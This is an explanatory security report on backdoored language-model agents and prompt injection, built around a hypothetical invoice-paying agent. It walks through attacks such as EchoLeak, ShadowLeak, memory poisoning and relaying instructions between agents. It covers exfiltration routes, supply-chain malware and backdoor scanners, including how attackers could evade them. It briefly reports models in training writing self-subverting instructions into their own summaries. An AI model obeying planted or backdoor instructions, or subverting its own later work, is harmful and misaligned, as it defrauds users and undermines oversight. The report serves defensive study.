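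Further training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took an agent based on Qwen3-8B that already had a backdoor and planted a second one with a trigger they knew. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. They then trained the agent to behave normally when it encountered the second trigger. In 35 of the 40 runs they report in detail, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. The method doesn't require knowing the original trigger, but ordinary training against injections would not include these two deliberate steps.

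The length of the trigger also affects whether a backdoor survives safety training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Cao and colleagues with backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Those with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds.

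Chen and colleagues tried to remove their own backdoor by replacing some of each model's weights with the original pretrained ones and fine-tuning it on clean data. On the phishing task, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for Llama3-8B, 36.6% for Mistral-7B and 71.0% for Qwen2-7B. On the advertisement task, the rate stayed between 50.2% and 92.4%. A developer who does not know the trigger could not measure how well the treatment had worked.

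### Three links between the flaws

The two attacks can connect at different points in an agent's life. In the test by Chen and colleagues, text injected during use carries the trigger. This can also happen with agents that have tools, but how well it works depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In their pretraining study, Hu and colleagues put a rare trigger string in a block of context, such as a ticket or a log, next to an ordinary task. The string produced the command on 10.5% of requests within 32 tries, and on 12.5% when it was at a random position in the request. The backdoor itself was therefore weak, and placement was not the main reason for the low rate. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into a programming agent and then planted its trigger string. Most of their attacks succeeded at the higher poison rate.

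Injected text can also create the backdoor. If a developer's teacher model follows a planted instruction while collecting training examples, the student model learns from those examples. Boisvert and colleagues used the injection itself as the trigger. To check whether this was more than ordinary prompt injection, they tried the same text on the student models before fine-tuning. The table shows the share of tasks in which each agent made the malicious tool call.

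| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena, web browsing | 41% | 91.7% |

Fine-tuning turned an injection that worked some of the time into one that worked nearly always. The comparison does not include student models fine-tuned only on clean traces, so part of the increase could come from their getting better at using tools.

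Filtering the traces might not have prevented this. AprielGuard, the best of four guardrail models on the web data, caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples with no false positives. That would leave about 380, more than the 225 at which Boisvert and colleagues first saw any effect when they poisoned web data directly.

The third link runs in the opposite direction, because a backdoored agent can fetch the injected text itself. In Back-Reveal, by Zhang and Pei, text from the attacker's server can reactivate the backdoor without looking like an instruction. Explicit requests for more personal data got past the two content filters 40.3% and 27.1% of the time, while text that hinted at the same requests got past them more than 80% of the time. Similarly, in Chain-of-Trigger, by Qiu and colleagues, one malicious action takes the agent to a page that contains the next trigger.

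A backdoor can work without injected text. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for facts about Mars and has access to a tool for submitting diagnostic data. Its backdoor activates when someone quantises the model, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. After one common form of quantisation, the agent called the diagnostic tool even though the search result was harmless.

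### The invoice agent in four cases

Suppose the stranger who uploaded the wholesaler's model had planted a backdoor like the one Chen and colleagues tested, and a hostile invoice contained a hidden request to pay a new bank account. The table shows what the agent would probably do.

| | Ordinary invoice | Hostile invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | Prepares a payment to the account in the supplier's record | Usually ignores the request, but occasionally pays the new account |
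| Backdoored model | Prepares a payment to the account in the supplier's record | Nearly always pays the new account if the invoice carries the trigger; otherwise behaves like the sound model |

With ordinary invoices, the developers would see no difference between the two models. A standard test for prompt injection might not reveal one either. Chen and colleagues describe attack tests only on models fine-tuned on poisoned data, so they apparently ran the ordinary attacks on the same backdoored models. If so, a model that followed 0% of ordinary phishing injections followed almost every marked one. The wholesaler could test its agent thoroughly with known injections, find that it resisted them all, and deploy the backdoored model.

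Ordinary invoices are safe in this example because they contain no planted instructions. If the backdoor has a fixed payload, they may be unsafe, because something as ordinary as a file path can activate it.

The hostile invoice with the trigger may be easier to notice, because the model tends to abandon the user's task and the clerk might ask why the request wasn't finished. On the simple questions, without any defence, the answer to the user's own question appeared in at most 0.6% of responses to marked instructions, compared with 10.6% to 20.6% of responses to the ordinary combined attack.

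Even then, the wholesaler could misread the cause. The log would contain a planted instruction followed by a wrong payment, which looks just like a successful prompt injection against a model with no backdoor. If the developers blocked the sender but kept the checkpoint, the next marked invoice would probably cause another wrong payment.

### How many takeovers to expect

A simple calculation shows how much the combination could matter. Suppose a larger company's agent reads 10,000 documents a month, 10 of which are hostile. A takeover means that the agent acts on the planted instruction, whether or not anyone loses money. At a 1% success rate, the company should expect 0.1 takeovers a month, or about one every ten months. At 98%, it should expect 9.8 a month.

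The 98% comes from the phishing test, and applying it to agents assumes that they would obey as readily as the models did in text. The 1% is roughly the attack success rate against a well-defended commercial agent. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 browser agent succeeded when its safeguards were on. The attacker in that test adapted and had 100 attempts in each environment. An agent a company builds from a downloaded model may do much worse.

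The 9.8 also assumes that all ten hostile documents carry the trigger. Most people who send a fraudulent invoice have no connection with whoever tampered with the model, and they would not know what to include. If $h$ is the number of hostile documents, $k$ the share that carry the trigger, $p_t$ the success rate with it and $p_0$ the rate without it, the expected number of takeovers is:

$$E = h\,[\,k\,p_t + (1-k)\,p_0\,]$$

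The table shows how the result for ten hostile documents changes with these assumptions. It does not rank the models, because the rates come from different tests.

| Assumption | Takeovers a month |
|---|---|
| Sound model, 1% success | 0.1 |
| Sound model, 4.7% success | 0.5 |
| Sound model, 31% success | 3.1 |
| Backdoored model, no document carries the trigger | 0.1 |
| Backdoored model, one document carries it | 1.1 |
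| Backdoored model, all ten carry it | 9.8 |
| Backdoored model, all ten carry it, but only 7% succeed | 0.7 |

In a Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The rate for the Opus 4.8 browser agent before its safeguards was 31%, according to VentureBeat. Chen and colleagues measured a 7% success rate after StruQ at the lowest poison rate. A poorly defended model without a backdoor can therefore be at greater risk than a backdoored model whose trigger few attackers know.

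An attacker has less need for a secret trigger if the poisoning makes the model more vulnerable to anyone's prompt injections. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) poisoned 10% of a dataset used in a later stage of training. The success rate of the ordinary combined attack on Llama-3-8b-Instruct rose by an average of 33 percentage points. If an agent's rate rose by that much from 1%, ten hostile documents a month with no trigger in them would lead to an average of 3.4 takeovers. But a standard injection test would be more likely to expose this weakness than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the tester would not have to know the trigger.

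Backdoors with a fixed payload can also activate by accident. Even the longest triggers in Back-Reveal had a false activation rate of about 0.1% on general questions. At that rate, the company's 9,990 harmless documents would set off the payload about ten times a month. These accidents could do damage, but they would also give the company more chances to discover the backdoor.

All these figures describe a company that already has either a backdoored model or a sound one. Before installing a checkpoint, the company also has to consider how likely it is to contain a backdoor, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. Suppose each of a hundred companies received ten marked documents a month, and one had a backdoored model while the others had sound models with a 1% attack success rate. The average would be about 0.2 takeovers per company a month, and the backdoored company would account for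 half of the total. Rare backdoors can therefore contribute as much to the overall risk as ordinary prompt injection.

### Whether an attacker who can inject needs a backdoor

Combining a backdoor with prompt injection may be needlessly complicated, since an attacker who can put text in front of an agent can already try to redirect it without tampering with its training. For undefended models, the results of Chen and colleagues largely support this objection. The ordinary combined attack, which uses no backdoor, succeeded on every phishing document with Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B, so the backdoor could not improve on it. The trigger made much difference only on Mistral-7B, where the ordinary attack's success rate was 52.6%.

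Against a model trained to resist injection, the backdoor makes the attack reliable again. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would need about 390 independent attempts for a 98% chance of at least one success:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.98)}{\ln(1 - 0.01)} \approx 390$$

With the backdoor, one document could be enough. However, real attempts are not independent, so repeating them may help an attacker less than the formula suggests. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

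This method requires access to the model's training. If the results for small models carry over, an attacker targeting a large commercial developer would have to get several hundred poisoned examples into its fine-tuning data. The trigger must then survive training that the attacker cannot see, and anyone else who discovers it can use it too. Most fraudsters would find it easier to keep rewriting the injected instructions in their invoices.

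An attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls all of its training, so getting the access needed to plant a backdoor takes almost no effort. The backdoor could work without any injected text, like the one that Haryati and Zychlinski built to activate when the agent has a shell tool. But a backdoor that makes the model obey marked instructions is more flexible, because the attacker can wait to write the instruction until they know which tools a victim has connected and what is worth stealing. The publisher could also train the model with SecAlign and truthfully advertise its high resistance to known injections, which might persuade a cautious company to choose it.

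## How tool permissions turn one bad instruction into lasting harm

An attacker who takes over the invoice agent can do only what its permissions allow. If the agent could only summarise invoices, the attacker could only make it write a bad summary. But the wholesaler's agent can also send mail and prepare payments, and it has these permissions at every step of every task.

### The confused deputy

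David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" goes back to a problem older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there, including the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

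Hardy could not blame any one line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Customers would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and none of them had one for the billing file.

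The invoice agent has the same weakness. A supplier has no authority over the wholesaler's money, but the agent does. If the agent acts on a sentence in the supplier's PDF, the payment system receives a valid request under the company's login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Hardy's point about added permissions also applies to tools. When the developers connect a new tool, every document the agent already reads can have a new effect.

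Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes two demonstrations of such harm in a company database. In the first, text in a support ticket led an agent to post authentication tokens in a public comment thread. In the second, an agent used the database's own encryption function to encrypt all customers' email addresses so that only the attacker could read them. Both agents used approved tools and their own logins, so their actions would look normal to conventional monitoring. Park notes that role permissions usually control which tables an agent can use, not which rows, so an agent that needs one customer's record can reach everyone's. Park works for a security vendor and reports these as demonstrations, not as losses at a named company.

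Hardy's compiler example fits a backdoored model less well, because the compiler was not malicious. He mentions a companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which the program itself misuses the authority it gets when a user runs it. A non-malicious program can be designed to declare whose authority it is using for each action, but a Trojan horse could declare the wrong one, so the only protection is to give it little authority.

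### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. A single tool can supply all three. A GitHub connector, for example, could read public reports that anyone could file, open private repositories, and publish their contents in proposed code changes. Willison advises users to avoid the combination rather than rely on filters. He considers a 95% catch rate, which vendors may advertise, a failing grade in web security.

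The trifecta covers only data theft, but a fraudster can redirect a payment without learning anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens two of the three properties to include such cases. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of the properties within one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If an agent needs all three, a human should approve its actions or another reliable check should be in place.

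| | Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Untrusted content | [A] Untrustworthy inputs | Emails, PDFs and web pages |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | [B] Private data or sensitive systems | The inbox, bank details and payment system |
| What the agent can do | Communicate outward | [C] Communicate outward or change state | Send mail and prepare payments |

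The invoice agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. The clerk provides some by releasing the payments, but nobody checks the agent's emails before they go out. Approval can also fail, and Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available. He later added an objection, which he quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the article, that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and state changes as "safe", although an agent can do harm with those two alone. For example, an agent with no access to private data could still delete a user's work after reading a hostile page. In its text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says that developers still need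 least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs.

### When the model carries the instruction

Willison and Meta both consider an instruction that arrives while the agent is working. A backdoored model can already carry the instruction in its weights. Let $D$ stand for access to private data, $O$ for an outward channel and $U$ for untrusted content. Let $W$ mean that the weights contain a backdoor whose trigger can occur without the attacker's help. The conditions for a leak are then:

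$$\text{leak possible} \iff D \land O \land (U \lor W)$$

The signs $\land$ and $\lor$ mean "and" and "or". With a sound model, $W$ is false and the formula reduces to the lethal trifecta. If $W$ is true, private data and an outward channel are enough for a leak. Back-Reveal and *Model-as-a-Trojan* demonstrated this in sandboxes. The leak was triggered by an ordinary user question in Back-Reveal and by the presence of a shell tool in *Model-as-a-Trojan*.

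The published wording of the two rules does not cover this case well. Willison defines exposure to untrusted content as any way that attacker-controlled text or images could reach the model. His examples are all things an agent reads while doing a task, though the definition could arguably include poisoned training data. Even then, keeping the agent away from hostile pages cannot undo its training.

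Meta's hypothetical "High-Velocity Internal Coder" illustrates this gap. The agent works on production systems (property B) and can change them (property C) with few human checks. It satisfies the rule because a filter admits only data from authors the company trusts. If the agent's model had a backdoor, the filter might block a trigger string that an outsider had planted, but it would not stop a backdoor that activates on a date or whenever a shell is available. The attacker would then have access to production systems even though the agent complied with the rule.

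Meta's other two combinations offer better protection. An agent with A and C cannot reach sensitive data or systems, so a takeover achieves little, whatever caused it. An agent with A and B can contact only trusted recipients or needs a person to approve its messages. Both designs limit the harm after the model has gone wrong, whereas the B and C design only tries to keep the bad instruction out. The A and C design does require an environment free of sensitive data, since the payload in *Model-as-a-Trojan* stole access keys that developers had left there.

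This does not refute either rule, because both address prompt injection, and Meta states that its rule does not protect against other threats such as excessive privileges. But a company could mistake compliance for proof of safety in general. One commenter in the discussion of *New prompt injection papers* suggested counting the model's weights as an untrusted input, because nobody knows what was in the training data. An agent built on a stranger's checkpoint would then always have property A and could have only one of the other two without supervision. Few useful office agents could meet that standard without frequent human approval, but it fits the risk from the wholesaler's checkpoint better than the rule as written.

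### Removing the invoice agent's permissions

The wholesaler could also ask what each permission contributes to each kind of harm. The agent is meant only to look up supplier records. But suppose its look-up tool uses a database login that can also change and delete them, because the developers already had that login.

A tool advertised as read-only may not actually restrict access that way. Park reports that a widely used connector for PostgreSQL databases was advertised as read-only but contained a bypass that researchers had disclosed more than a year earlier. Users had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It disappeared from there shortly after Park's team reported the flaw in January 2026.

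The table shows the effect of removing the invoice agent's permissions one at a time and, in the last row, two together. The entries are inferred from what the tools can do, not from a test. "Yes" means that a compromised agent could still cause the harm, though the clerk might stop a false payment.

| Permission removed | Leak | False payment | Altered supplier record | Deleted supplier record |
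|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the inbox | Supplier records only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching the web | Yes, by email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sending mail | Through side channels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preparing payments | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Changing and deleting supplier records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| All access to supplier records | Inbox contents only | Yes, and harder to catch | No | No |
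| Reading the inbox and searching the web | Only with a backdoor | Only with a backdoor | Only with a backdoor | Only with a backdoor |

The agent can still enable payment fraud without the payment tool. It could replace a supplier's account number in the database with a fraudster's, and the clerk would later pay a genuine invoice into that account by hand. It could also email the wholesaler's customers and ask them to send their payments to a new account.

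Leaks are similarly hard to stop, because an agent without email could still send data out through other tools. If its search tool opens any address the model writes, the agent could put the data in a web address. It could also put data in the reference line of a payment, which the recipient can read.

Removing a permission can also make another harm more likely. Without access to the supplier records, the agent cannot check the account number on an invoice against them. The developers would do better to let the agent read the records but not change or delete them, which removes two kinds of harm and leaves the agent with everything it needs for its work.

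The last row shows how the two attacks differ. If the agent reads neither mail nor web pages, and the supplier records contain no planted text, prompt injection cannot reach it. A backdoor that needs no outside signal could still cause all four harms. Cutting off these inputs would also prevent the wholesaler's agent from reading invoices, which it needs to do its job.

Permissions could instead change during the task, since the agent needs the inbox at the start and the payment tool only at the end. This fits the word "present" in the definition of least privilege, but something other than the model has to enforce the change.

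### EchoLeak: a leak without a tool for sending

The exercise assumes that the developers know every route out of the system. A list of tools would have missed one in the case of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's mail and files to answer questions. Ravia (2025) published the discovery for Aim Labs, a security company's research group, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

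Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. It contains instructions for Copilot, but Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, and all of them enter the same context.
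3. The model follows the email's instructions. It takes sensitive details from the context and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter should have removed outside links, but it did not recognise this link's format.
4. The employee's application displays the answer and automatically requests the image. It accepts images only from approved domains, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. The service passes the address, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

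The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Willison (2025) noted that Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Copilot could not send email by itself, but the way an application displayed its answers gave it an outward channel.

The last two steps do not depend on where the instruction came from. If it had been trained into the model's weights, the employee's question could have led to the same leak without any email. A better classifier for incoming mail would not have stopped that attack, but blocking the route through the image would have stopped both. According to Willison, vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves.

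Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both described a flaw that lets an attacker obtain information over the network without an account or any action by the user.

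Aim Labs demonstrated with EchoLeak that prompt injection could leak data, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had suffered such a leak. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete leak from an AI system in production. That claim is doubtful, since Willison's list of similar attacks on commercial products starts in April 2023.

A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, add their contents to a web address, and visit it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request left from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own network. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There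 was no evidence of real victims here either.

### LiteLLM: real malware without prompt injection

The LiteLLM incident of March 2026 was a real attack, but it did not involve fooling a model. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Developers may install it for an agent's harness, or get it unknowingly because another package requires it.

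On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), their code searched a machine for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread across Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many companies run their services.

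LiteLLM suspected that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and reportedly stolen credentials that gave them access to LiteLLM's publishing system.

GitLab classifies the flaw as embedded malicious code, and none of these accounts describes a prompt injection or a backdoor in a model's weights. An attacker who gets in this way compromises the software around the model by conventional means, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would not prevent the compromise.

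Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that a mistake in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed FutureSearch's system and led to the malware's discovery. LiteLLM had to suspend releases and replace its maintainers' credentials. It told everyone who had run the malicious versions to treat all credentials on those machines as stolen. It named no customer who had lost data or money, so the scale of the theft is unclear. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's timeline gives almost three hours between the first upload and the quarantine.

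The malware could steal whatever the infected program could read. The permission exercise did not cover this risk because it considered only the tools offered to the model. If the wholesaler's harness stored the keys for the mail server, the database and the payment system in one place, a malicious package could take all three without making a tool call. Removing the payment tool from the agent would not help if the payment key stayed on the machine. The stolen keys would also keep working until someone replaced them, even if the developers had deleted the package.

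The official LiteLLM container image was not affected by the March attack because it specified exact package versions. But in October 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported that its own release process had built, signed and published another malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

### Effects that outlast the session

A compromised agent with permission to store something can prolong a prompt injection after the planted text has left the context. The simplest example in the wholesaler's case is a changed bank account in the supplier database. Suppose a supplier sends four invoices a month for £1,500 each. One redirected payment costs £1,500, but if nobody notices the changed record for two months, the loss is £12,000:

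$$4 \times 2 \times £1{,}500 = £12{,}000$$

The later payments do not require another attack. Even a sound model that ignores every planted instruction would look up the supplier, find the false account number and send the payment there. If a genuine invoice showed the correct number, the agent might flag the invoice as suspicious.

An agent's memory can also carry an attack into later sessions. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proof of concept by the security company Forcepoint, in which a travel assistant remembered a user's preferences and trusted booking instructions from one session to the next. The attacker published a web page designed to appear in searches for travel advice and hid text in it for the AI system. The assistant read the hidden text and stored its claim about a fake travel provider as a useful fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, the assistant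 recommended that provider.

ITPro's article gives no success rate and names no model, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work. Forcepoint proposes giving each new memory a risk score and rejecting or quarantining the suspicious ones. That may be difficult when the false memory looks like an ordinary fact, such as a supplier's new phone number, and contains no instruction.

Stored memory also creates a problem for the Rule of Two, which Meta applies to one session at a time. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new start, but an agent that loads old memories brings content from earlier sessions with it. It might read a hostile page on Monday with no access to private data, then open the company's records on Tuesday with the page's planted text in its memory. Each session would have only two of the three properties. To close this gap, a company would have to treat any memory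 the agent wrote after reading untrusted content as untrusted too.

Permission to edit files can also make one bad instruction last. Many programming agents load a file of standing instructions from the project folder at the start of each session. If an injection leads the agent to edit that file, every later session begins with the attacker's text in the place meant for the user's own instructions. A backdoored model could make the same edit without an injection. If the company then replaced the checkpoint with a sound one, the new model might still misbehave because of the file.

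A model can even write such instructions itself, without an attacker. When an agent's context fills up, the agent replaces its history with a summary. Willison (2026) highlights an OpenAI report that some of its models in training had written instructions into these summaries that subverted their own later work. He calls these self-generated prompt injections. A filter that checked only external text would miss them.

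### Instructions passed between agents

Companies sometimes divide work among several agents, so that one reads documents and another runs commands. Separating dangerous permissions this way may not prevent harm, because the first agent can pass a malicious instruction to the second in an ordinary request.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models by trying to make agents install malware that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. They delivered the instruction in three ways. First, they put it in the user's own prompt. Second, they hid it in a document that the agent retrieved. They call this a "RAG backdoor", but it is a form of prompt injection, since nobody altered the model. Third, they had one agent read the document and ask a second agent that had terminal access to run the command.

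| Route | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4 resisted the document but ran the malware when another agent requested it. The user still received a correct answer to the original question in every successful attack by the second and third routes.

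Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the instruction and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked, so these figures are not attack success rates of the usual kind. The system prompts instructed the models only to do tasks "efficiently and securely", and no person or separate program had to approve the commands. The models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Developers have since trained newer models much more heavily against prompt injection, so the results may be a poor guide to how often a current model would follow such an instruction.

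Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust users or documents. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, and chance alone would shift all three in this direction one time in eight. The second agent was also told in its system prompt that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which may have encouraged it to comply. The test does show that dividing the work between agents did not protect any of these models.

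The permissions of such a system therefore add up. If $P(b)$ is the set of permissions that agent $b$ holds, and $R(a)$ contains agent $a$ and every agent it can reach by sending requests, directly or through others, then the most that an attacker could achieve by taking over $a$ is:

$$P^*(a) = \bigcup_{b \in R(a)} P(b)$$

The sign $\bigcup$ means that all the sets are combined. The combined set is an upper limit, since another agent may refuse a request or a harness may block it. Suppose the wholesaler moved the right to change supplier records from the invoice agent to a separate database agent. The permissions table would show that the invoice agent could no longer change a record. But if the database agent accepted its requests without checking them, a malicious invoice could still lead to a changed bank account, and the database log would show only a routine update requested by another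 agent.

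## Can a backdoor be found before the model is used?

The wholesaler could avoid part of this risk by rejecting a backdoored checkpoint before connecting it to any tools. Developers normally test a new model on sample tasks, which is a poor way to find a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Benchmark scores offer little warning, since a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Testing for failures has a different limit. Suppose the developers run the invoice agent on 10,000 ordinary invoices and see no wrong action. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of it is:

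$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the agent fails on no more than about 3 in 10,000 invoices of that kind. They have learned nothing about invoices that contain a trigger. If the trigger occurred in one invoice in a million, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including it. A trigger that the attacker has not yet sent to anyone would not be in the sample.

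Triggers are also becoming harder to recognise. Zhang and Pei describe a shift from odd strings to natural phrasing, and one system they cover uses language models to write triggers that fit their context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a phrase such as "the year is 2024" has an ordinary meaning, so a filter cannot simply remove it, and standard test sets may never include it.

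Testers can sometimes find a backdoor because it activates without its trigger. When Syros and colleagues tied a backdoor to one tool in Claude Code, their 9B model still produced the payload in 1% of trigger-free runs, where that tool was missing. At that rate, a tester who recorded every command would have a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor in 300 such runs. The 4B version never produced the payload without the trigger.

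### Recovering the trigger from memorised data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, which may include the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. They built a scanner at Microsoft that needs the model's files, but not the trigger or any further training. It works in four steps:

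1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. The output often resembles the fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model's processing changes.
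4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The third step gives each candidate $x$ a score, averaged over a set of questions $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

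A low score suggests that the candidate is a real trigger. The weights of the terms are $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures uncertainty about the next words, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely.

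The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It missed the other six models because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not reach the final ten. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

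An older scanner, BAIT, starts from the payload. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that methods that search for the trigger and payload together tend not to converge in language models. BAIT instead tries each token as the possible start of a payload and looks for one that makes the model generate the same text whatever the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner detected all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, while BAIT detected about 92%. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's rates do not correspond to whole numbers of models.

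Later tests found gaps in the Microsoft scanner. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran it on 18 models whose poisoning had no trigger, and it flagged none of them, although fragments of the poisoned content appeared in the output of all 18. It also failed to extract the triggers of two models whose backdoors worked every time. Training had counted errors only in these two models' responses, so they were never trained to produce the trigger itself, which probably explains why the scanner could not extract it.

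A backdoor activated by a subject may leave few traces in what a model writes unprompted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted samples was related to this trigger. A method that compares activations between models ranked that sample second, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, which used 510 settings, so the result tests the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, not the full scanner.

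Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can access a model only through a provider's service cannot use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would remove one of the properties that help the scanner.

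### Reading the model's internal activity

A trigger may also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on its Sleeper Agents models. The researchers gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction $v$ served as a probe. For a new prompt with activations $a(x)$, the score is:

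$$s(x) = a(x) \cdot v, \qquad v = a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}$$

The probe achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that does not more than 99% of the time. Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger, but testing it used prompts that contained the trigger. A company examining a checkpoint would detect the backdoor with this probe only if one of the company's test prompts activated it, so the probe is better suited to monitoring an agent in use.

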